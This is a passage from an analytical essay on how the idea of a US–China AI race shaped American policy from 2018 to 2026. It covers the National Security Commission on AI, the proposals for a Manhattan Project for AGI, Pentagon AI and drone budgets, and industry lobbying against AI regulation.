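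That percentage doesn't prove bias by itself, because a programme directed at Chinese espionage would be likely to charge many people with ties to China. Some of the spying was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal secrets about jet engines. The programme's spread into other kinds of cases is more troubling. Prosecutors charged several university scientists over what they had disclosed about their Chinese connections, not over any theft of secrets, and some of those cases collapsed. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial prejudice in its decisions but admitted that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

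McInerney's study does not show that talk of an AI race caused any of this. McInerney interpreted selected examples and did not measure how common such language was. The China Initiative also grew out of broader fears about trade secrets and university research, and few of its best-known cases concerned AI. But both the initiative and talk of an AI race treated individual scientists as part of a contest between nations. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed denying Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. The sponsor, Tom Cotton, compared admitting them to letting Soviet scientists into American laboratories during the Cold War.

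## The National Security Commission on AI and the call for a Manhattan Project, 2018–2026

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which warned in 2021 that China could lead the world in AI within ten years. The commission wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on civilian AI research by 2026, but the Trump administration requested about $2.2 billion for that year. The Pentagon's requests grew much faster, from $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 to over $100 billion for AI, networks and drones in 2027. In 2024 a second commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, but Congress did not set one up.

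### Schmidt's forecasts of 2017

Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, had already made much of its case in November 2017, in the Washington talk where he overstated the goals of China's AI plan. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he summarized the plan as saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. He gave a different forecast of his own when answering a question. He assumed that the American lead would continue for the next five years but shrink fast, and that the two countries would then "kind of be at the same level, possibly". The forecast he attributed to the plan was the one that made the news, in Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

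China had not caught up by 2020 in the kind of AI that came to matter most. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 that year and ChatGPT in November 2022, and no Chinese company matched either at the time. By 2025 Chinese companies were close but not ahead, and in December 2026 their best downloadable model was still about three months behind by Raschka's measure. The forecast for 2025 was therefore wrong about the best models, although someone counting patents could call it right. Schmidt's own guess was better, because it had the direction right and was only a few years early.

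Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was misleading. He still used the forecast in two of the ways Lewis describes. According to Defense One, he wanted more money for basic research and criticised President Trump for proposing to cut it by $4.3 billion, or about 13 per cent from 2016 levels. He also attacked Trump's travel ban for keeping out Iranian computer scientists, whom he wanted "working for Alphabet and Google".

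Schmidt compared the moment to Sputnik and to Eisenhower's interstate highways. He said the highways had benefited the country enormously, whether or not anyone had needed them to move missiles. Americans might invest in AI out of fear or a wish to lead, and he told the audience, "I don't care how we get there." In 1983, Robert Cooper had been just as relaxed about using the Japanese to sell DARPA's programme. But Cooper thought the Japanese were far behind, while Schmidt seems to have believed China would catch up.

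### The commissioners and their interests

Congress set up the commission in the defence act for 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the law told the commissioners to consider American competitiveness, "the means to sustain technological advantage", and the risks and ethics of military AI, among other things. They therefore began by asking how the United States could stay ahead, not whether it was in a race, which nobody had asked them to consider.

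According to NSCAI's list, members of Congress nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners and cabinet secretaries nominated three. Four commissioners held senior posts at companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz was a top scientist at Microsoft and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose these four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The companies were the obvious American suppliers, so they would probably have won it without the commission. The other commissioners included a NASA scientist, a university president and the vice chairman, Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary.

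Schmidt's financial interests drew the most criticism. Fortune (2020) pointed out that he had invested in AI start-ups and owned a large share of Google's parent company, and that he and several politicians appeared to be "stoking fears" of China to raise money for AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA while he chaired the commission. It had also backed Rebellion Defense, one of dozens of companies the Air Force picked to compete for orders worth up to $950 million.

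Warren relied on press reports and did not claim to have proved that Schmidt broke a rule. She asked whether officials had exempted him from any rules. Schmidt had told the government about at least one of his AI investments, but the public could not check what else he had declared. EPIC, a privacy group, says the government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure. EPIC had to sue to open up the commission's work, and in June 2020 a judge ruled that the law on public access to advisory committees applied to the commission. In their final report, the commissioners presented their public meetings and released documents as proof of their commitment to transparency.

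Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* adds that in 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into an investment with ties to Chinese AI. The group sees this as hypocrisy. The investment also meant that Schmidt stood to gain if Chinese AI did well, which complicates the idea that he raised the alarm for profit. He entered the arms business in 2023 by founding White Stork, which develops AI attack drones for Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

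### The commissioners' case for urgency

The commissioners' best argument was that if the government waited for proof that China had overtaken the United States, it might be too late to respond. This argument did not depend on China being ahead. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work borrowed it from Henry Kissinger, who had observed that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. Kennedy had reasoned similarly about missiles when he wanted to "err on the side of security". But the same reasoning could justify spending on almost any threat, so a government still has to judge how likely each one is.

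The commissioners' warning about chips was well founded. A single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips, and a blockade could have cut off the supply no matter which country had the better AI. The commissioners also expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI in cyberattacks and to combine it with cheap commercial drones. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. They wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when few politicians took AI as seriously.

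Their claims about who was winning had weaker support. Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commission wrote in its main report that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead within a decade if trends did not change (quoted in ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*). This was more careful than the dates Schmidt had given in 2017, and it moved the date by which China might overtake the US from 2025 to about 2031.

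*Accelerating AI Innovation*, the NSCAI chapter that asks for research money, relies mostly on evidence about the United States. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors left universities for industry. In 2019, 57 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies. Large technology companies were buying up most of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups, and research was concentrating on a single method, machine learning. Federal spending on all research and development had fallen from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.61 per cent in 2017, a smaller share than in 1953. These were reasons to support universities regardless of what China did. Robert Kahn of DARPA had made a similar complaint about neglected researchers in 1981, before Japan became the justification for his budget.

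### What the commission asked for

The commission listed its requests in an eleven-page appendix, NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*. These were among them:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $2 billion in 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Military AI research | $8 billion a year |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
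| Chip factories and chip research | About $34 billion in total |
| A new National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
| Independent testing of security AI that could affect Americans | $1.2 million a year |

The civilian research budget had been just under $1 billion in 2020. The commissioners chose $32 billion because it would bring AI funding close to federal spending on biomedical research. That comparison is little help in estimating how much the United States would need to spend to stay ahead of China. The education act took its name from the law Congress passed after Sputnik.

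Schmidt and Work called the combined $40 billion for civilian and military research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow. Work argued that small increases would not be enough, according to Defense One (2021). Schmidt and Work cited Eisenhower as a thrifty president who still paid for the highways, though his doubts about the missile gap make him an odd choice to support their case. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) put the cost of all the proposals at more than $170 billion and described them as aspirational.

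### What became law

Congress quickly adopted many of the cheaper proposals, including some in the defence act for 2021, before the commission had finished. Two members of the House, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik, had led the effort to create the commission. MeriTalk reported Stefanik telling a conference that they had worked to get its ideas into that act. A House committee then approved eleven more of the pair's amendments, for the 2022 act, by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*. The 2022 act also required the Pentagon to tell Congress whether it would carry out each of the commission's recommendations, according to Stanford HAI. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security told Simonite (2021), in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*, that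 it was "fantastic" to see so many of the ideas in legislation.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress provided about $52 billion for chip factories and research, more than the commission had wanted. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his allies with a major role and notes that companies he had invested in could benefit. But the commission was at most one of several causes. Congress had approved the outline of the chip programmes in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage was shutting down car factories at the time.

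Schmidt said, in a remark Warren quotes, that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". He had an interest in sounding influential, and a large sum in a bill may never be spent, because Congress often authorises spending and then declines to appropriate it.

That is roughly what happened to AI research. The federal office that adds up spending on computing research published the latest totals in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Subtracting the Pentagon's share from them leaves these amounts for civilian work:

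| Budget year | Commission's target | Civilian AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion approved |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion estimated |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion requested |

Government spending in 2024 was about three times the 2020 level. The Trump administration then requested a third less for 2026 than the estimate for 2025. Actual spending in 2026 may be higher than the request, because agencies tend to receive more for computing research than the president asks for. Congress never created the National Technology Foundation.

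The demand for $32 billion continued after the commission ended. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged Congress to reach that level "as soon as possible". Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director had by then used Schmidt's money to found a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), which argued again for more research funding that September. Its staff now thought that OpenAI and Google gave the United States a strong advantage, but that China was aggressively trying to close the gap.

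The commission asked for money when it considered China a peer, and its successor still asked when it considered the United States well ahead. That looks suspicious, but it also has an innocent explanation. Companies neglect research that won't be profitable soon, whichever country is leading.

The commissioners had predicted that the United States would not win if it relied too heavily on private companies to drive innovation. Since then, the country has mostly relied on private companies, given civilian research a small fraction of the funding the commissioners wanted, and kept a narrow lead. That lead does not prove them wrong, because the ten years run until 2031 and the government also restricted chip sales to China, as they had recommended.

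### The Pentagon's requests for AI and drones

Officials kept changing what they counted, which makes the Pentagon's requests hard to compare from year to year. The main published figures are these:

| Budget year | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems, mostly drones and other craft without crews |
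| 2027 | $53.6 billion | All craft without crews, including their upkeep and training |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI, computing centres and command networks |

Transformer cites the figures for 2021 and 2024 as evidence that AI budgets more than doubled as defence companies warned about China. The increase is real, but the choice of definition changes the total by more. The $5 billion estimate that Scharre used for 2020 was six times the Pentagon's own figure for 2021. The commission wanted $8 billion a year by 2025, according to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, but the 2025 request was less than a quarter of that by the Pentagon's narrow count.

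The steepest rise is partly an accounting change. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive $54.6 billion in 2027, about 240 times its previous $225.9 million. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates all the department's spending on uncrewed craft for the first time. Much of that spending used to be in other budgets. Comparing the $53.6 billion with the $13.4 billion for 2026 suggests that it would still roughly quadruple. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that most of the money also depends on the stalled $350 billion package.

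Competition with China only partly explains the increase. The group took over from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon had announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025 Replicator was "limping along" (Defense One, 2026) and members of Congress were complaining about its slow progress, so the link to China had not guaranteed it steady funding. When officials presented the 2027 request, the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officials could have drawn that conclusion from the war in Ukraine alone.

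### Palantir and Scale AI

Two companies whose leaders warned about China also won large contracts. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer mentions these warnings alongside Palantir's contracts, worth up to $10 billion, and a $249 million deal that Scale won from the Pentagon in 2022.

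Wang's testimony cannot have won Scale that deal, because he gave it in July 2023, after the deal was made. Palantir had been selling software to the armed forces for more than a decade, and its $10 billion is the most the Army can spend over ten years under an agreement that replaced dozens of contracts. The companies may still have helped to enlarge the budgets they were paid from. To show that, someone would have to compare them with similar firms that did not warn about China, or find officials who changed their minds after hearing the warnings.

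### Aschenbrenner's essay

Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb were already common by 2024. In 2019 Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military technology company Anduril, called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race, The Intercept reported. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman claimed in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". No public evidence of such a project has appeared since, and one unnamed official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

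Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its most influential form in his essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Once AI could do the work of AI researchers, he argued, companies could run huge numbers of copies and might make a decade of progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a lead of even a few months might decide the outcome. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to realize this and either steal American models or build their own. He therefore wanted much tighter security at the AI companies and a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electric power, and he predicted that the government would eventually take charge.

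The argument depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development that much. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, accept that the early stages of this are arguably visible in the work coding agents now do at AI companies. Aschenbrenner's claim about China was a prediction, and he did not say that Beijing was already racing.

He also argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But in that model greater enmity makes the leader take fewer precautions, and a crash programme to beat China would almost certainly increase enmity. The programme could also shrink the lead by persuading Beijing to start its own.

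Soon after the essay came out, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. According to Transformer, it now manages over $1.5 billion and mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. He profits if people take his advice, but someone who sincerely expected AGI would make the same investments, so the fund is poor evidence about his motives.

### The Manhattan Project proposal of 2024

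In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AGI its leading recommendation. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which the government ran in secret, this plan would have had private companies build the AGI with public money.

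One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state under Trump. The journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed the commission's report that month and wrote that it did not support the claim of a Chinese race to AGI. Several Chinese companies do want AGI, and their models have since come much closer to the best American ones. The recommendation would therefore be easier to defend today, but it would still need evidence about the Chinese government.

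The commissioners could fairly reply that nobody had proof of a German atomic bomb in 1939 either, and that fearing one was still reasonable. But the Manhattan Project carried on even after American investigators in Europe had learned, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. A project that large has built factories, and its staff and backers want to finish it even after the original reason for it has gone.

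Rendall and colleagues object that a race to AGI could also go wrong in three ways. The United States might lose. Either country might start a war for fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And the winner might lose control of its AGI, a risk the makers of the atomic bomb did not have to consider.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump used the comparison a year later for a different purpose. On 24 November 2025 he signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order opens with a claim that America is in a race for global technology dominance. It directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology.

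Genesis is closer to the shared research computing that Schmidt's commission had recommended than to a programme for building AGI. The order provided no new money, which only Congress can do. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or well over $30 billion in today's money. Six months before the order, in its 2026 budget request to Congress, the administration had proposed cutting the Department of Energy's AI research outside the nuclear weapons programme from about $560 million to $449 million, by NITRD's figures.

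## The race with China as an argument against AI regulation, 2018–2026

Schmidt and Aschenbrenner cited China because they wanted the US government to do more, but since 2018 technology companies have also cited it because they wanted the government to do less. Lewis's list leaves this use out. Its category of measures against a perceived risk could include dropping a rule to avoid losing to China, but a category that broad would cover almost any demand. The argument has had mixed results. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill after opponents warned that it would help China. In 2025 supporters of a ban on state AI laws gave a similar warning, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

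It is hard to tell when the argument has worked, because a company that cites China to stop a bill only needs Congress not to act, and Congress does not act on most bills anyway. A general who cites China to get money, by contrast, needs Congress to pass a budget.

### Facebook and the antitrust bills

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he said American companies also had to be free to innovate, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A news photograph of his notes showed an answer prepared in case anyone proposed splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Transformer points out that Zuckerberg had jogged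 around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, while trying to win over the Chinese government.

Congress passed no general privacy law after the hearing. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when a judge found that the company had no monopoly, in part because TikTok competes with it. TikTok is Chinese-owned, but it had won its American users under American rules.

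Since 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of big technology companies, has followed the use of the race with China as an argument against regulation. In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that a set of House antitrust bills would endanger national security. One bill would have restricted mergers by big American technology companies but not by their foreign rivals, and another would have made the American companies share data with other companies, including foreign ones. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

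Neither the antitrust bills nor the privacy bill became law, though the privacy bill also faced opposition unrelated to China. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would weaken California's stronger protections.

The lobbyists' picture of China was also out of date. China had passed its own data protection law by then, and in 2021 its regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. AI Now claims only that Chinese companies face limits on what they can do with people's data, not that China's privacy rules are adequate or well enforced.

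Other speakers argued against new AI rules by pointing to how heavily China regulates. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often tied light regulation to American values and that several senators took up the idea. One speaker warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". This argument treats new American rules as a step towards Chinese-style government, whereas Zuckerberg argued that China has so few rules that American companies couldn't compete under many. Both descriptions of China can be true, depending on the rule. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Chinese regulators, in their final rules for generative AI in July 2023, kept the security assessments and the demand for "core socialist values" but dropped a plan to license every service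 in advance.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Transformer calls it the first American proposal of its kind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives.

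The warning was most plausible for open-weight models. A developer can't control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, so opponents argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage American companies from releasing such models and leave the market to Chinese companies.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out models for their cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Neither objection concerned China, and Responsible Statecraft reported that opponents had also made ordinary economic arguments about innovation. There is therefore no good reason to attribute the veto to arguments about a race with China.

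Despite the veto, Chinese companies took the lead in downloadable models, as the bill's opponents had feared. The American position might have been worse with the bill in force. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### OpenAI's requests and the AI Action Plan

After revoking Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, Trump had his staff collect advice for his own plan. OpenAI replied in March 2025, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer found that the reply mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, freedom to train on copyrighted material, and relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation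 with federal officials. Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models.

OpenAI's copyright request shows how competition with China can strengthen a company's case for something it already wanted. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, so it would have wanted the freedom to train on copyrighted work even if China had no AI companies. Competition with China gave it a further argument, that American models might end up worse if Chinese developers could train on that work and American ones couldn't.

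OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Trump administration introduced as a way to win a race for "global dominance". The administration promised quicker permits for data centres and more government purchases of AI, and it told agencies to consider directing money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan did not address copyright, but Trump said in his speech at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from, and that China did not make its companies pay.

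The plan also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks. Anthropic had asked the government in its submission to develop the ability to run such tests, and it too had mentioned China's progress. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, launched a push for AI legislation in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead". People who want safeguards can also invoke the race, though companies have more often invoked it to argue against safeguards.

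### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Abiri writes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Two weeks before the vote, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

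On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also wanted to beat China, including Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, who had said so at the hearing. They opposed the ban because states had passed laws to protect children online and to stop people from imitating musicians' voices with AI, Republican governors wanted to keep their powers, and Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state laws that the ban would suspend.

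Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The vote on the ban is a clear exception. So is the second attempt, in which supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed in early December 2025. Transformer saw the defeat as a sign that the industry was fighting a losing battle.

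Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which also invoked a race with adversaries. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and told his advisers to draft a preemption law. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress acts. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as still divided and inactive on AI in September 2026.

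### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety. He signed one on 2 June, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most powerful models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes this as a sharp change for a president who had called Biden's safeguards onerous. By September he was again playing down such checks to avoid losing the edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

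Six days after the signing, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead if Washington regulated too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

By his figure, if every model waited the full 30 days under the order, the delay would equal roughly a ninth to a sixth of the American lead. But a company can keep using a finished model internally and training the next one while officials examine it. The company would lose a month of sales and its customers a month of use, though Chinese researchers would not gain a month on American ones, as they might if the order stopped training for 30 days.

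### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It has raised over $100 million, according to Transformer. Meta started two more super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere.

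Meta also funds the American Edge Project, a campaign group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation with two Chinese scientists, Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. He said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". This charge is harsher than the usual one that regulation would help China, because it portrays people who want regulation as China's dupes.

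Leading the Future did not always bring up China with voters. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. The group's advertisements attacked him over an old job at Palantir, which makes software that immigration officers use, so the election result can't show whether voters fear losing a race to China. The group's money may also influence candidates it never advertises against, if they keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming the next target.

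There is some testimony that talk of China persuades officials. The investor Marc Andreessen has described conversations in Washington in which officials began by supporting regulation but agreed, once he mentioned China, that "we need to beat the Chinese". The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Andreessen was describing his own persuasiveness, and Hashim was inferring that the argument works because lobbyists keep using it. Both may be right, but lobbyists also keep using arguments that fail, as they did with preemption.

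Some politicians were already convinced. Executives and lawmakers have met since 2023 at the Hill and Valley Forum, which Jacob Helberg helped found to counter Chinese influence on American technology. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, gave the keynote in March 2026. In *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, Munis (2026) identifies that enemy as China.

### What the critics found

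In "When the Chips Are Down", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how the technology industry used the race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They also find that officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations believed in the race but drew opposite policies from it. Biden's officials concluded that they had to restrict China's access to technology, while Trump's concluded that they should remove rules at home and sell American technology as widely as possible. David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

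The reversal shows that people's belief in the race determines very little about which policies they support, so someone who opposes a safety rule needs a further argument about that rule. It does not show that anyone was insincere, since people who believe in the race can sincerely favor different policies.

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. The US Air Force of the 1950s is one example. The comparison is only partly right. Air Force officers had secret intelligence about the Soviet Union. AI companies know a great deal about their own models, but there is little reason to think they know more than anyone else about the Chinese government's plans.

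The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and that funded two of the think tanks behind Biden's approach to China. That funding is a reason to check Transformer's claims, most of which rest on public statements.

In a 2025 update, the AI Now Institute argued that the industry had moved on to an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies wanted investment, subsidies and other help as well as freedom from regulation, on the grounds that their success was in the national interest. AI Now thinks this could make the largest companies seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. It also found that the argument could hurt companies, since officials who take the race seriously may stop Nvidia from selling chips to China.

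### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether dropping rules would help a country win it. Abiri argues that the case for dropping rules depends on three conditions: the resulting lead must last, the rules must slow development enough to matter, and winning must make the country safer even after counting the new dangers.

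For the first, Abiri uses Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models:

| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences on Chatbot Arena | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a test of competition problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

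The gap between the United States and China closed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to how quickly AI spreads. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, and researchers often change employers. If moving faster gains a country a lead of only a few months, that lead is not worth giving up safeguards for.

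The scores on MMLU and MATH exaggerate how much the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. The best models were approaching full marks by the end of 2024, so the gap on those tests had to shrink. But Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap at the end of 2026 also supports Abiri's view that American leads don't last.

David Sacks can draw the opposite conclusion from almost the same fact. Abiri reasons that the lead is short whatever the government does, so it is not worth much sacrifice, while Sacks reasons that the country can't risk losing any of so short a lead. They disagree about how much a few months are worth, which depends on whether AI soon speeds up its own development. If it does, a short lead could matter enormously, but so could a mistake made in a hurry, which is the subject of the third condition.

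Abiri argues that unregulated AI could first help hackers and propagandists, then help people who want biological weapons, and eventually produce AGI that nobody controls. In each case a country could win the race and still suffer from its own technology. This is the best part of the argument because it holds even if China is racing as hard as it can.

Abiri's evidence on how fast AI spreads also weakens the case for relying on American rules. If a Chinese company can release a comparable model three months later for anyone to download, a rule that stops an American company from releasing a dangerous model delays misuse by about three months. Some rules, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, don't have this weakness because they apply whichever model the customer used. For dangers from the models themselves, the United States would need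 China to adopt similar rules, and each side's talk of winning makes that harder to negotiate.

### The case for fewer and more uniform rules

Opponents of regulation can accept that no single law would make America lose the race, because many small burdens can add up and the American lead is small enough for that to matter. Chinese regulators seem to have reasoned similarly when they softened their rules in 2023. Abiri cites Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation who thinks lenient rules may give China's AI companies a short-term advantage.

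The complaint about differing state laws is more concrete. Suppose each of the 50 states requires a safety report that takes 200 hours to write. If all the states accept the same report, a company spends 200 hours. If each requires a different report, it spends 10,000 hours, or the working year of about five people. OpenAI would hardly notice, but the work would occupy half the staff of a ten-person start-up for a year. A large state can also set rules that companies follow everywhere, though people in other states never voted for the legislators who wrote them.

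This is a good argument for a single national standard but a poor one for the ban proposed in 2025, which would have suspended state laws without putting a standard in their place. States can also reduce the problem themselves. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language copied from California's SB 53, according to Transformer. SB 53 places its main duties on the largest developers, so state laws on other subjects, such as AI in hiring, would burden the hypothetical start-up more.

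China's rules are not fully uniform either. Wu (2025) finds that local governments there have been pivotal in testing and carrying out AI policies, and that both countries are drifting towards a fragmented system. If differing local rules slow AI down, they may do so in both countries.

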